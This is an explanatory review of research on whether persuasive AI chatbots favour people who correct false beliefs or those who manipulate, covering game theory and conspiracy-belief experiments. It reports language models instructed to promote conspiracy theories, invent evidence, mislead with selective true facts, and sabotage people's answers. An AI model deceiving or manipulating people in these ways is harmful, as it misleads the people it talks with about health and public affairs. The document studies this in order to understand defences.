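# The Offense-Defense Balance of Persuasive AI Dialogue

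## What the question asks and how persuasion is measured

In persuasive AI dialogue, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is used to try to change a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions over several turns of conversation. Anyone with access to such a model can use it this way. A health agency can use one to talk parents through their doubts about a vaccine, and a group that wants those parents to refuse the vaccine can use the same model to persuade them. The offense-defense balance concerns which side gains more when both have the technology.

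Whether AI systems can induce true and false beliefs equally well is an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, lists it among its evidence gaps. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) describe the wider issue as a possible shift in the balance between people who seek to inform and people who seek to manipulate.

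### The offense-defense balance

The term "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars first applied it to the capture of territory. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defined it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defense, the ratio is 3 to 1, which favors the defender.

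Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extended the idea to other kinds of conflict. On their account there is no single balance. One exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. They write the success an attacker can expect as a function of what each side invests:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here S is the success of the attack, A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. An analyst can use the function to measure the balance either by fixing a level of success and finding the ratio of investments needed to reach it, or by fixing the ratio and finding the resulting level of success.

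Either measure can change as both sides spend more, even if they spend in constant proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because attackers go through the gap. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increased spending by both sides first favors the attacker, who finds more gaps, and later favors the defender, who closes them. Cheap AI has roughly the same effect as everyone investing more at once, so it could shift the balance even if it gives both sides the same capabilities. Whether this pattern carries over to persuasion is uncertain. Correctors could in principle cover every topic on which someone spreads falsehoods, but this would not protect people as fully as a finished wall, because a person who has heard a correction can still talk to a manipulator the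 next day.

The phrase "offense-defense balance" also covers several outcomes that may not change together. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists stability, the extent of damage, vulnerability and difficulty among its meanings, and argues that the useful question is how AI shifts the balance, whatever it was before.

### Attack and defense when the target is a belief

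In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why results from computer security may not transfer to harms that work through people. A software company can often write a patch within weeks of learning about a flaw. The patch removes the flaw completely and spreads over the internet, but social weaknesses seldom have a patch. In their example, criminals committed fraud by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognize one another by voice, a habit nobody wants to abolish. Persuasion has the same difficulty, because manipulators exploit people's readiness to change their minds when they hear what sounds like evidence, and those who correct false claims depend on that readiness too. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that warning the public about untrustworthy content is burdensome, particularly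 if people come to distrust true information as well.

From here on, the defense is a corrector, a persuader who tries to move people toward what the evidence supports. The offense is a manipulator, who tries to move people whatever the evidence says, using false or misleading means when they help. The military terms fit loosely, because both sides work by persuasion and the defender often arrives second, when the false belief is already in place. The labels therefore refer to the persuader's aim, regardless of who speaks first.

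They also leave open whether each statement is true. A manipulator can mislead with accurate facts by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context, which researchers call paltering. Costello and colleagues found that a model told to use only accurate claims could still raise belief in conspiracy theories, though by much less than it had without that instruction. A corrector can also be wrong, because the evidence may change after a health agency has written its instructions, or because the model may get a detail wrong while defending a sound conclusion. It can even argue dishonestly for something true. In some of the same experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence when arguing against a conspiracy theory as well as for one.

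Other researchers use a different definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It separates the harm in the process, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from the harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the person changes and is worse off for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence. A definition that depends on what the evidence supports is easier to apply in an experiment, because a fact-checker can compare a claim with the record but cannot see whether a listener was reasoning. However, it fits only questions the evidence can settle. A study can measure how persuasive a model is on tax rates or immigration levels,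 but there are often no grounds for calling one side the corrector.

### What dialogue changes

A language model can respond to each person's own reasons, and each additional conversation costs little to generate. Leaflets and broadcasts give everyone the same arguments and cannot answer objections, while a canvasser can answer them but only for one household at a time.

In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, each participant described in their own words a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and this description became the first message to the model. Participants then wrote about 120 words on average over the whole conversation, while the models wrote roughly 820 to 2,580, depending on the version. The median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes. Few human persuaders could produce that much specific argument in that time about any theory a stranger named. The conversational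 format also adds to the persuasive effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversation moved opinions about three points further than a short written message from the same model.

Both sides get these advantages. A corrector can find out which doubt a person has and address it, where a general information campaign might miss it. A manipulator can likewise find out what a person suspects and exploit it. Both still have to reach an audience, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distributing content often costs more than producing it.

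### How a standard experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from online experiments with a common design. The largest one described here, by Hackenburg and colleagues, included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and covered 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them or to a control group with no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

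Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. Studies need a control group because ratings can change without any persuasion, as when people answer carelessly or reconsider after seeing a question twice. Many studies give this group a control conversation with the model on an unrelated topic, so that both groups spend time talking to an AI. The effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings at the end, usually adjusted for each person's starting rating. Some studies contact participants again weeks later to see how much of the change remains.

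Some studies depart from this design in ways that change what their results mean. Costello and colleagues used no control group because earlier trials had found almost no change after unrelated chats. They assigned every participant to a model arguing either for or against the conspiracy theory, and measured the change from the first rating to the second. This design is well suited to comparing the two directions, but the estimated size of each effect depends on the earlier trials. Akbulut and colleagues had a control group, but its members read information cards that favored one option. Their effects therefore measure what conversation adds to slanted reading, which is a stricter test than a comparison with no persuasion. They also asked participants to act on their final view, once by making a commitment in principle and once with money, while most studies measure only stated beliefs.

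### How to read the results

A shift of 12 percentage points means the average rating moved 12 points on the 100-point scale, say from 50 to 62. It does not mean that 12 percent of people changed their minds. The average would shift by the same amount if everyone moved up 12 points, or if 12 people in 100 went from complete disbelief to complete belief and the other 88 didn't move. These outcomes are very different for many purposes, so the spread of individual changes matters as well as the mean.

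Researchers also report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings were spread. In one experiment by Costello and colleagues, a model arguing for conspiracy theories raised belief by 13.6 points. They also report this result as a 25 percent increase from the starting average of 55, and as 1.19 standard deviations. The last figure seems very large partly because the study admitted only people whose first rating fell between 25 and 75, so the ratings were close together, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the ratings had been spread evenly over the whole scale, the standard deviation would have been about 29 points, and the same shift would have been 0.47 standard deviations.

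Points are therefore the safer unit for comparing studies, but they can still mislead. People who start at 95 can rise by only five points, while people who are unsure have room to move either way. Studies also use points to measure different things. A table of results in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a 12-point change in views on policy, a 17-point change in beliefs about trivia answers, and a 40-point rise in the error rate of people whom an AI was trying to sabotage, and it would be meaningless to rank these three by size.

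### Reach, shift and retention

The effect of one conversation on one willing participant is only part of what decides a contest over public belief. For each side the balance depends on three quantities:

- reach, the share of a population that actually has the persuasive conversation;
- the average shift per conversation, in percentage points;
- retention, the share of that shift that remains at a later measurement.

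Multiplied together, they give the lasting change in the population's average belief:

**population shift = reach × average shift × retention**

To compare a corrector with a manipulator, multiply each one's reach, effect per conversation and the share of that effect that lasts. Suppose that both move people by 12 points per conversation and that 40 percent of the change lasts, in line with the 36 to 42 percent that Hackenburg and colleagues found for one model after one month. A corrector who reaches 1 percent of adults then shifts average belief by 0.01 × 12 × 0.4, or about 0.05 points. A manipulator who reaches 5 percent shifts it by 0.24 points, five times as much, without being any more persuasive. To match that while still reaching only 1 percent, the corrector would have to move each person 60 points. The reach figures are invented, but they show how easily differences in audience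 size can outweigh the differences in persuasiveness that experiments are designed to detect.

Most experiments measure only the average shift in participants' views. They pay people to take part, so they don't measure how many people the AI would otherwise reach. Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary engagement a critical bottleneck, because it is unclear how many people would hold a long, fact-heavy political discussion with an AI outside a survey. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for exposure. They concluded that AI persuasion was somewhat cheaper than ordinary campaigning but probably not yet a substantial threat to democratic societies, because exposure is hard to scale.

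It is hard to compare how long corrected and false beliefs last. Researchers can correct a participant's belief and measure it again two months later, but it would be unethical to leave a participant that long with a false belief they had instilled. Costello and colleagues therefore had a second AI conversation rebut the false claims before participants in the pro-conspiracy condition left the study, so the experiment cannot show how long the false belief would have lasted without the rebuttal.

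The formula is simplified in other ways too. The average shift has to be the shift among people who would really have the conversation, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than paid study participants. A tiny average change across the population can also hide harm if a few people act dangerously on a new belief. The formula also treats the two sides' audiences as separate, although some people will hear from both.

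### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, discuss the proposal to have a second model argue against deceptive AI content. They note that the proposal assumes "a good guy with an LLM" can counter the deception and that the truth will come out in debate. Those are separate assumptions, and the proposal also assumes that the people who heard the deception will hear the reply.

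True claims have a persuasive advantage if arguing for them shifts people's beliefs further, on average, than arguing for false ones, when the model, audience and conversation length are the same. An experiment can test for this advantage without any participant hearing both sides.

Testing whether rival persuaders cancel out requires exposing the same person to both. Two equally strong persuaders might return someone to their starting point, but the later speaker might also prevail, or the person might stop trusting either. Results from one-sided conversations cannot show which would happen. If the person began with a false belief, even perfect cancellation is a poor result for the persuader trying to correct it, because the person still holds it.

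Reach, or who gets a hearing, depends on money, on the companies that run chatbots and online platforms, and on what people choose to spend time on. A clear truth advantage doesn't help a corrector persuade people who only talk to the manipulator's chatbot.

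## Theoretical arguments about truth and competing persuaders

Philosophers and economists argued about whether open debate favors truth long before people could debate with machines. Their arguments cannot settle what happens with AI, but they identify conditions under which a corrector should win. Some of those conditions fit the way people use chatbots much better than others.

### Why truth might win

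In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asks why people hold as many sensible opinions as they do, when ninety-nine people in a hundred are unable to judge any given question that isn't self-evident. He answers that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Wrong opinions, he writes, "gradually yield to fact and argument", but he adds that people must hear the facts and arguments to be affected by them. Mill was arguing against censorship, and his claim concerns what happens over a long time in a society where anyone may contradict anyone. He did not predict that truth would win any particular argument, and his claim doesn't cover someone who hears a falsehood from a chatbot and never hears a reply.

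In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than others assume because they evaluate what they hear. They compare a message with what they already believe and ask whether good arguments support it. They also consider whether the speaker is likely to know, has their interests at heart, and could be held to account for a mistake. If people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, a persuader with the evidence on their side has an advantage. Costello and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why AI might favor accurate beliefs, although their own experiments found no consistent truth advantage.

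Several of these checks work poorly on a chatbot. A user usually cannot see who wrote its instructions or what that person wants, and has no way to punish it for lying. Comparing a message with existing beliefs can also work against someone correcting a false belief, because the correction conflicts with what the listener thinks. The remaining check is the quality of the arguments, which listeners can judge only as far as they can tell real evidence from invented evidence. Even without AI, not everyone accepts Mercier's conclusion. *Book Review*, a review of *Not Born Yesterday* on the blog Traditions of Conflict, agrees that people are discriminating but doubts that this makes successful deception rare.

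In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone, from asymmetric weapons, which work better for whoever is right. Violence, rhetoric and good filmmaking are symmetric. A public health institute can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Whichever side wins does so "by coincidence", because it happened to have the better director. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in ideal conditions, because the side that is right can present stronger evidence and cite more experts.

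Alexander sets demanding conditions for a productive debate. Two people with opposing views must both want to talk, respect each other, have no audience to impress, and agree on what they are discussing. His main complaint is that such debate doesn't scale, because it changes minds slowly and one person at a time. Persuasive AI dialogue removes much of that limit, and it is also private, patient and usually on topic. But it fails another of his conditions, that each party be open to being wrong, because an operator has told the model which conclusion to reach. A conversation with a manipulator's chatbot can therefore look like a good debate to the user. Alexander also became less confident that reason always favors the right side, and suggested in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) that it may sometimes favor the wrong one.

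### Why falsehood might win

A persuader who is free to lie can choose the most compelling claim available, without being limited to true claims as an honest persuader is. Alexander quotes the journalist Tim Harford, who argues that important truths are often dull and that "it is easy to manufacture new, more engaging claims".

The argument sounds decisive, but it proves less than it seems to. Let A be the set of true statements that support the true conclusion, B the set of true statements that seem to support the false one, and I the set of inventions a manipulator could add. An honest corrector uses the best of A and the manipulator uses the best of B and I together. Adding options can never make the best option worse, so

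best of (B or I) ≥ best of B

and permission to lie helps the manipulator or at worst makes no difference. Nothing follows about how the manipulator's best argument compares with the best of A. Mill and Mercier think A is much stronger than B, because the evidence really does point one way. Pessimists think the inventions close the gap. Which of them is right depends on how convincing an invented claim can be to someone who doesn't check it, and no amount of theory can supply that.

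If listeners respond to the number of claims they hear, a manipulator has an advantage over a corrector who sticks to the truth, because the manipulator can invent more claims. The corrector's supply is most limited on obscure topics, where little evidence exists. David Rand, a psychologist who has worked on several of the main experiments, told Science News that a bot that needs a million facts will "run out of good ones" and have to fill its quota with worse ones.

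Corrections can be weak, late or unheard, but they are unlikely to strengthen the false belief. Pessimists once argued that correcting people makes them cling harder to it. Alexander describes how two researchers reported this "backfire effect", two others failed to find it, and all four then ran a larger study together, which found that fact-checking generally did not backfire.

### Whether refuting still costs more than asserting

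The best-known argument that falsehood has an advantage over truth is Brandolini's law, which says that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed it in 2013. For example, someone can assert in one sentence that a vaccine causes infertility. To refute this properly, a doctor has to find out where the idea came from, read the studies and explain what they found. By then, the first speaker has moved on to another claim.

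A language model can write a refutation with about as little effort as an assertion, so Brandolini's law may no longer hold for AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. The effort of producing detailed arguments, which is the subject of Brandolini's law, therefore seems to have held human persuaders back. But the study compared AI with people, so it doesn't show whether honest or dishonest persuaders gain more when arguments take less effort to produce.

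A refutation takes up the reader's time as well as the writer's, and AI has not made reading any faster. Suppose a false claim takes 20 words and an adequate answer takes 100. At 240 words a minute, ten claims take 50 seconds to read and ten answers take more than four minutes, whether a doctor or a machine wrote them. Many readers will stop before the end.

Refuting a falsehood also requires someone to find out what is true. For old falsehoods, this work is mostly done. People have been rebutting the theory that NASA faked the moon landings for decades, and a model trained on those rebuttals can produce them on demand. But a manipulator can invent a new story about deaths at a local clinic with almost no effort, and someone has to call the clinic to correct it. AI therefore helps most in refuting claims that others have had time to investigate, which gives a manipulator who knows this a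 reason to keep inventing new ones.

Dialogue helps the corrector in one way that Brandolini's law doesn't account for, because a chatbot has to answer only the claims that the listener finds convincing. In the example above, a listener convinced by only two of the ten claims needs 50 seconds of answers, which is as long as the manipulator took to make all ten.

### Rivals who expose what the other hides

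Economists have studied a more precise version of Mill's idea. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1986, examines the common belief that competition among self-interested advocates brings out all the relevant facts. In its model, a decision maker depends on people who know more and care about the choice. These people may keep silent or be vague, but they cannot lie, because the decision maker can verify whatever they say.

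Even with only one advocate, a clever listener can learn everything. For example, if a used car's condition is a whole number from 1 to 10 and the seller can prove it, the seller of a 10 will do so to get the highest price. Buyers then know that a silent seller's car is a 9 at best, so the seller of a 9 does better by proving it than by letting buyers assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to an 8 and so on down, until buyers take silence to mean that the car is a 1. This works only if buyers assume the worst about anything left unsaid, which they can do only if they know what the seller could have told them and what the seller wants. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between persuaders may be unnecessary with such a listener, and is not generally enough with an unsophisticated or poorly informed one.

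Opposed interests change this. Imagine two advocates who both know all the facts and want opposite things, and follow what happens if the listener is about to choose wrongly:

1. The listener has heard some of the facts and is leaning toward a choice that differs from the one they would make if they knew everything.
2. Because the advocates want opposite things, a mistake that benefits one of them hurts the other.
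3. The advocate whom it hurts would prefer the fully informed choice, and can bring it about by proving the missing facts.
4. That advocate therefore speaks up, and the mistake does not survive.

When two persuaders compete, the listener doesn't have to work out what each might be hiding, because the other has a reason to reveal it. Someone deciding whether to get a vaccine might hear from an opponent that it often causes fever, and then from a doctor that the disease it prevents is far more dangerous. If the doctor leaves out the fever, the opponent mentions it. This is the strongest theoretical argument that two persuaders are better than one, and it holds even when neither cares about the truth.

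### Competition over what to find out

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the advocates already have the facts. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica instead assume that the persuaders start out knowing no more than the listener, and that each chooses what information to gather and communicate.

An example from the same economists' earlier work on a single persuader shows why the choice matters. A prosecutor wants convictions. Of all defendants, 30 percent are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would convict 30 percent. The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately blunt test, one that flags every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. The share of defendants flagged is then

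0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of those flagged are guilty (0.3 out of 0.6), which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. Convictions rise from 30 to 60 percent, even though the prosecutor has not lied and the judge understands exactly how the test works.

Half the flagged defendants are innocent, so a defense lawyer who can order further tests gains from any test that brings the probability of guilt below 50 percent for some of them. The prosecutor can answer with another test that raises it again for part of that group. One side gains by revealing more as long as the judge is unsure about anyone. The process can therefore stop only when the judge knows who is guilty, and convictions are back at 30 percent. Gentzkow and Kamenica show more generally that, under their assumptions, adding persuaders or making their interests less alike never reduces the information revealed and tends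 to increase it, and that complete opposition leads to full disclosure.

This guarantee depends on the assumption that each persuader can run any test, including one that builds on a rival's test. If the defense lawyer can't afford a laboratory, they can't respond to the prosecutor's blunt test, and the guarantee no longer holds. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) make this assumption explicit in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. They reach a similar result when persuaders see their test results privately but can report them only in verifiable form.

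### What fails when claims can be invented and attention is short

In slides for a talk on *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that American free-speech law, limits on media ownership and adversarial courts all rest on the idea that competition makes people better informed. Courts come closest to the conditions in the theory. In court, unlike in a conversation with a chatbot, witnesses risk prison for lying, lawyers can cross-examine them, and jurors must hear both sides.

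Milgrom and Roberts's argument fails most seriously at step 3, which requires the injured advocate to be able to prove the missing facts. If a manipulator's model invents a study and the corrector's model replies that no such study exists, the listener has two contradictory statements and no proof of either. They could look for the study, but most people in the middle of a chat will not make the effort.

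Between provable claims and free invention lies the more realistic case where lying is possible but costs something. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, analyzes two advocates with opposed interests who both know the truth and each send a private report to a decision maker with two options. In simplified form, each advocate's payoff is

payoff = gain from getting the preferred choice − k × C(size of the lie)

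where C rises with the distance between the report and the truth, and k measures how costly lying is in general. Honest reports cost nothing. Each advocate has a largest lie worth telling, beyond which the cost exceeds the gain. When lying is impossible, the decision maker learns everything. When it is free, the reports contain no information at all, because each side would say the same thing whatever the truth was. In between, Vaccari finds that both advocates sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate. A decision maker who gets conflicting reports knows that at least one of them is false, but cannot always work out which, and sometimes chooses wrongly.

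On this account, AI does harm by reducing k. Vaccari describes the cost of lying as partly the effort of misrepresenting the facts and partly the expected loss of reputation and future influence. The effort has nearly disappeared, because a model can fabricate a detailed and plausible source in seconds. The reputational loss varies widely between persuaders. A health agency caught inventing evidence would lose trust that took decades to earn, whereas an anonymous operator can open a new account. Vaccari also finds, as other economists had in a related model, that when the cost of lying rises for one advocate, the other reveals more. If this carries over to chatbots, making fabrication harder for manipulators would also lead other persuaders to reveal more.

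People may be more honest than these game-theoretic models imply. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports experiments in which rival experts addressed people acting as jurors. Competition produced more truthful statements than game theory predicts. But the experts were human, and some may have disliked lying. An AI model that follows its operator's instructions lacks this reluctance unless its developer has trained it to refuse to lie.

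Short attention would be a problem even if nobody could lie. Suppose 300 good studies support a vaccine's safety and three flawed ones cast doubt on it, but a listener has the patience for only three studies from each side. Each advocate can present three, so the evidence looks evenly balanced. The corrector can say that 297 more studies exist, but the listener has to take that on trust. Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* examines a related problem, in which a speaker who cannot lie chooses which true arguments to present to a listener who doesn't know what other arguments exist. The buyer of the used car could treat silence as a bad sign because the scale ran from 1 to 10, but a patient who has never heard of a side effect won't notice that the doctor has failed to mention it.

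The theory also assumes that both sides have an advocate, which is not true for many false beliefs. A conspiracy theory about a secret society may have thousands of promoters and no organized opponents, because nobody's income or election depends on refuting it. Cheap AI could help here, since a general-purpose chatbot can argue against a conspiracy theory that no institution would pay a person to rebut, but only if someone who believes it asks the chatbot about it.

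Finally, the order and privacy of the conversations matter. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), another model in which lying carries a penalty, the best way to consult informed people is to hear those with opposed interests one after another and in public, so that the second speaker knows what the first said. Chatbot conversations are private, so a corrector learns what the manipulator told someone only if that person repeats it. People often remember a conclusion long after forgetting the argument for it.

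### Whether equal persuaders cancel out

A more modest hope is that rival persuaders will at least neutralize each other. David Broockman, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies campaign persuasion, commented on the large British experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in the NBC News article *AI chatbots used inaccurate information to change people's political opinions* (2025). If both sides of an issue used such chatbots, Broockman said, "I would guess it would cancel out". People would then hear more persuasive arguments on both sides. This was a guess made to a reporter, which the experiment had not tested, though others have since repeated it as if it were a finding. It was also about political issues, where often neither side is correcting a falsehood.

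Under Broockman's guess, persuasive AI is what Alexander calls a symmetric weapon, and both sides have it. Even so, their effects balance only if they use it on the same scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manipulator and a corrector are equally skilled and each moves a listener 12 points in their own direction, but the manipulator reaches 40 percent of people and the corrector reaches 10 percent. If hearing from one doesn't affect a person's chance of hearing from the other, 0.40 × 0.10, or 4 percent, of people hear both.

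| Whom people hear | Share of population | Shift toward the false belief | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manipulator | 36% | +12 points | +4.32 |
| Only the corrector | 6% | −12 points | −0.72 |
| Both | 4% | 0 points | 0 |
| Neither | 54% | 0 points | 0 |
| Everyone | 100% | | +3.60 |

Average belief moves 3.6 points toward the falsehood, although the persuaders are perfectly matched. Their efforts cancel out for only 4 percent of people. The calculation covers the immediate shift and does not include how much of it lasts.

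The corrector might try to do better by seeking out people who have already talked to the manipulator. Suppose all 10 percent of the corrector's audience comes from that group. Then 30 percent hear only the manipulator, 10 percent hear both and nobody hears only the corrector. The average shift is 0.30 × 12, which is again 3.6 points. As long as opposite shifts simply add up, the overlap between the audiences makes no difference to the average, which depends only on each side's reach and effect:

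**net shift = (manipulator's reach × shift) − (corrector's reach × shift)**

A truth advantage would help only slightly. If arguing for the truth made the corrector 50% more persuasive, raising its effect from 12 points to 18, the net shift would fall from 3.6 to 3.0.

Opposite shifts may not simply add together, however. Suppose whoever speaks last wins completely, so people who hear both end up 12 points toward the last speaker's side. If the corrector always comes last, the net shift falls to 3.1 points with independent audiences, and to 2.4 if the corrector talks only to people the manipulator has already reached. If the manipulator always comes last, the net shift rises to 4.1 points with independent audiences. The result then depends a good deal on timing and targeting. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of a model's arguments for a conspiracy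 theory.

Even if both sides had equal reach, some people would still be misled. If each side independently reached 40 percent of people, 24 percent would hear only the manipulator and move 12 points away from the truth, while another 24 percent would hear only the corrector and move 12 points toward it. The average shift would be zero, but the public would be more divided.

Reaching people on this scale may be impossible for either side. Kalla (2026) points out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. If both sides have tiny audiences, the net shift in opinion will also be tiny, even if one side persuades far more people than the other.

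A manipulator may also want the two sides to cancel out. Tobacco companies could benefit from making the public think that experts disagreed, without convincing smokers that cigarettes were safe. Some of the research they paid for, on other causes of the same diseases, was accurate. Against such a manipulator, a correcting chatbot fails if it is only as convincing as its opponent, because a listener who decides that nobody really knows is as useful to the manipulator as one who believes the lie.

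## Experiments in which chatbots correct conspiracy beliefs and vaccine doubts

Many psychologists have doubted that evidence can talk people out of conspiracy theories. The usual explanation is that these theories meet a need for control, certainty or a sense of being different from others, so facts don't address the real reasons for belief. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis, pooled 273 effect sizes from experiments with 27,996 people. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports that the average effect was only 0.16 standard deviations. It suggests instead that interventions do poorly because committed believers often know more about their theory than the skeptics who argue with them, and because two people who believe the same theory may do so for different reasons. A general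 rebuttal misses most of those reasons, but a language model can answer whichever ones a person gives.

### The 2024 experiments

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a one-sentence statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the participant's reasons and rating and told it to argue against the theory over three rounds of messages. So someone who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks because of how one building fell would get an answer about that building. A control group talked with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats make better companions than dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes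 on average.

The two main experiments included 2,190 Americans who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or higher. Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. News reports usually described the result as a 20 percent reduction, which is relative to initial belief. Treated participants' belief fell by 21 percent in the first experiment and 19 percent in the second, compared with 1 and 3 percent in the control groups. In the first experiment, 27 percent of treated participants finished below 50, on the side of disbelief, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

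Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. About 14 percent did not respond, but even if they had all returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. By contrast, less than half of one model's effect on political opinions lasted a month in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

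Belief also fell in theories that people might be expected to defend hardest, by 10.6 points for claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. The drop was smaller among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, at 5.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). People who trusted AI or public institutions more tended to change their beliefs more.

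Treated participants also became less likely to believe theories that the conversation had not mentioned. Average belief in a list of 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the treatment group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, treated participants also became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but their stated willingness to join a protest supporting it did not change significantly.

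A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a set of representative conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. About 1 percent of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's program of mind-control experiments. The model had instructions to argue against these too, but belief in them did not fall significantly, and the effect differed from the effect on false theories by about 21 points. This hints at a truth advantage, but the evidence comes from perhaps two dozen people, and the model may not have argued very hard against events that its training data describe as real.

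### The correction to the 2024 data

In 2026 the journal *Science* issued a formal warning to readers about the 2024 paper, which it had published. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (2026) explains that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that an error in merging files had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

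In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand replaced the public dataset with a corrected one. After screening, it contains 748 people from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second, and 2,044 of them rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The main finding stands, since the summary still gives a reduction in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The point estimates above come from the original analysis and may be slightly off.

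Replications are more reassuring than a reanalysis of the same data. Brendan Nyhan, a Dartmouth College political scientist who was not on the research team, said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (2026). Their work is useful partly because Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in several of the follow-up studies.

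### What makes the conversations work

The 2024 experiments showed that the conversations reduced belief, but did not show why. The evidence might have persuaded people, or they might have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or enjoyed a patient and friendly conversation. Measuring the beliefs could also have produced some of the change, because explaining a belief in detail can itself make a person less sure of it.

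In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment used GPT-4 and included 1,290 Americans, whose belief averaged 82 at the start. The table shows the average fall in belief for each version of the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points (95% confidence interval) | Fall in standard deviations |
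|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | 0.54 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | 0.57 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | 0.65 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | 0.46 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | 0.59 |
| Rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | 0.66 |
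| Belief rated before the participant elaborates on it | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | 0.52 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | 0.22 |

Only the ban on facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect, which fell to about a third of its usual size. The model still told people that their theory was false. It then used analogies and stories, and usually asked them to think about people affected by the events, such as victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

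The other results are less conclusive than they look, because with groups of this size the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the standard effect. It shows that a corrector can admit its aim and still persuade people, but it could have missed a small drop in persuasion caused by the admission.

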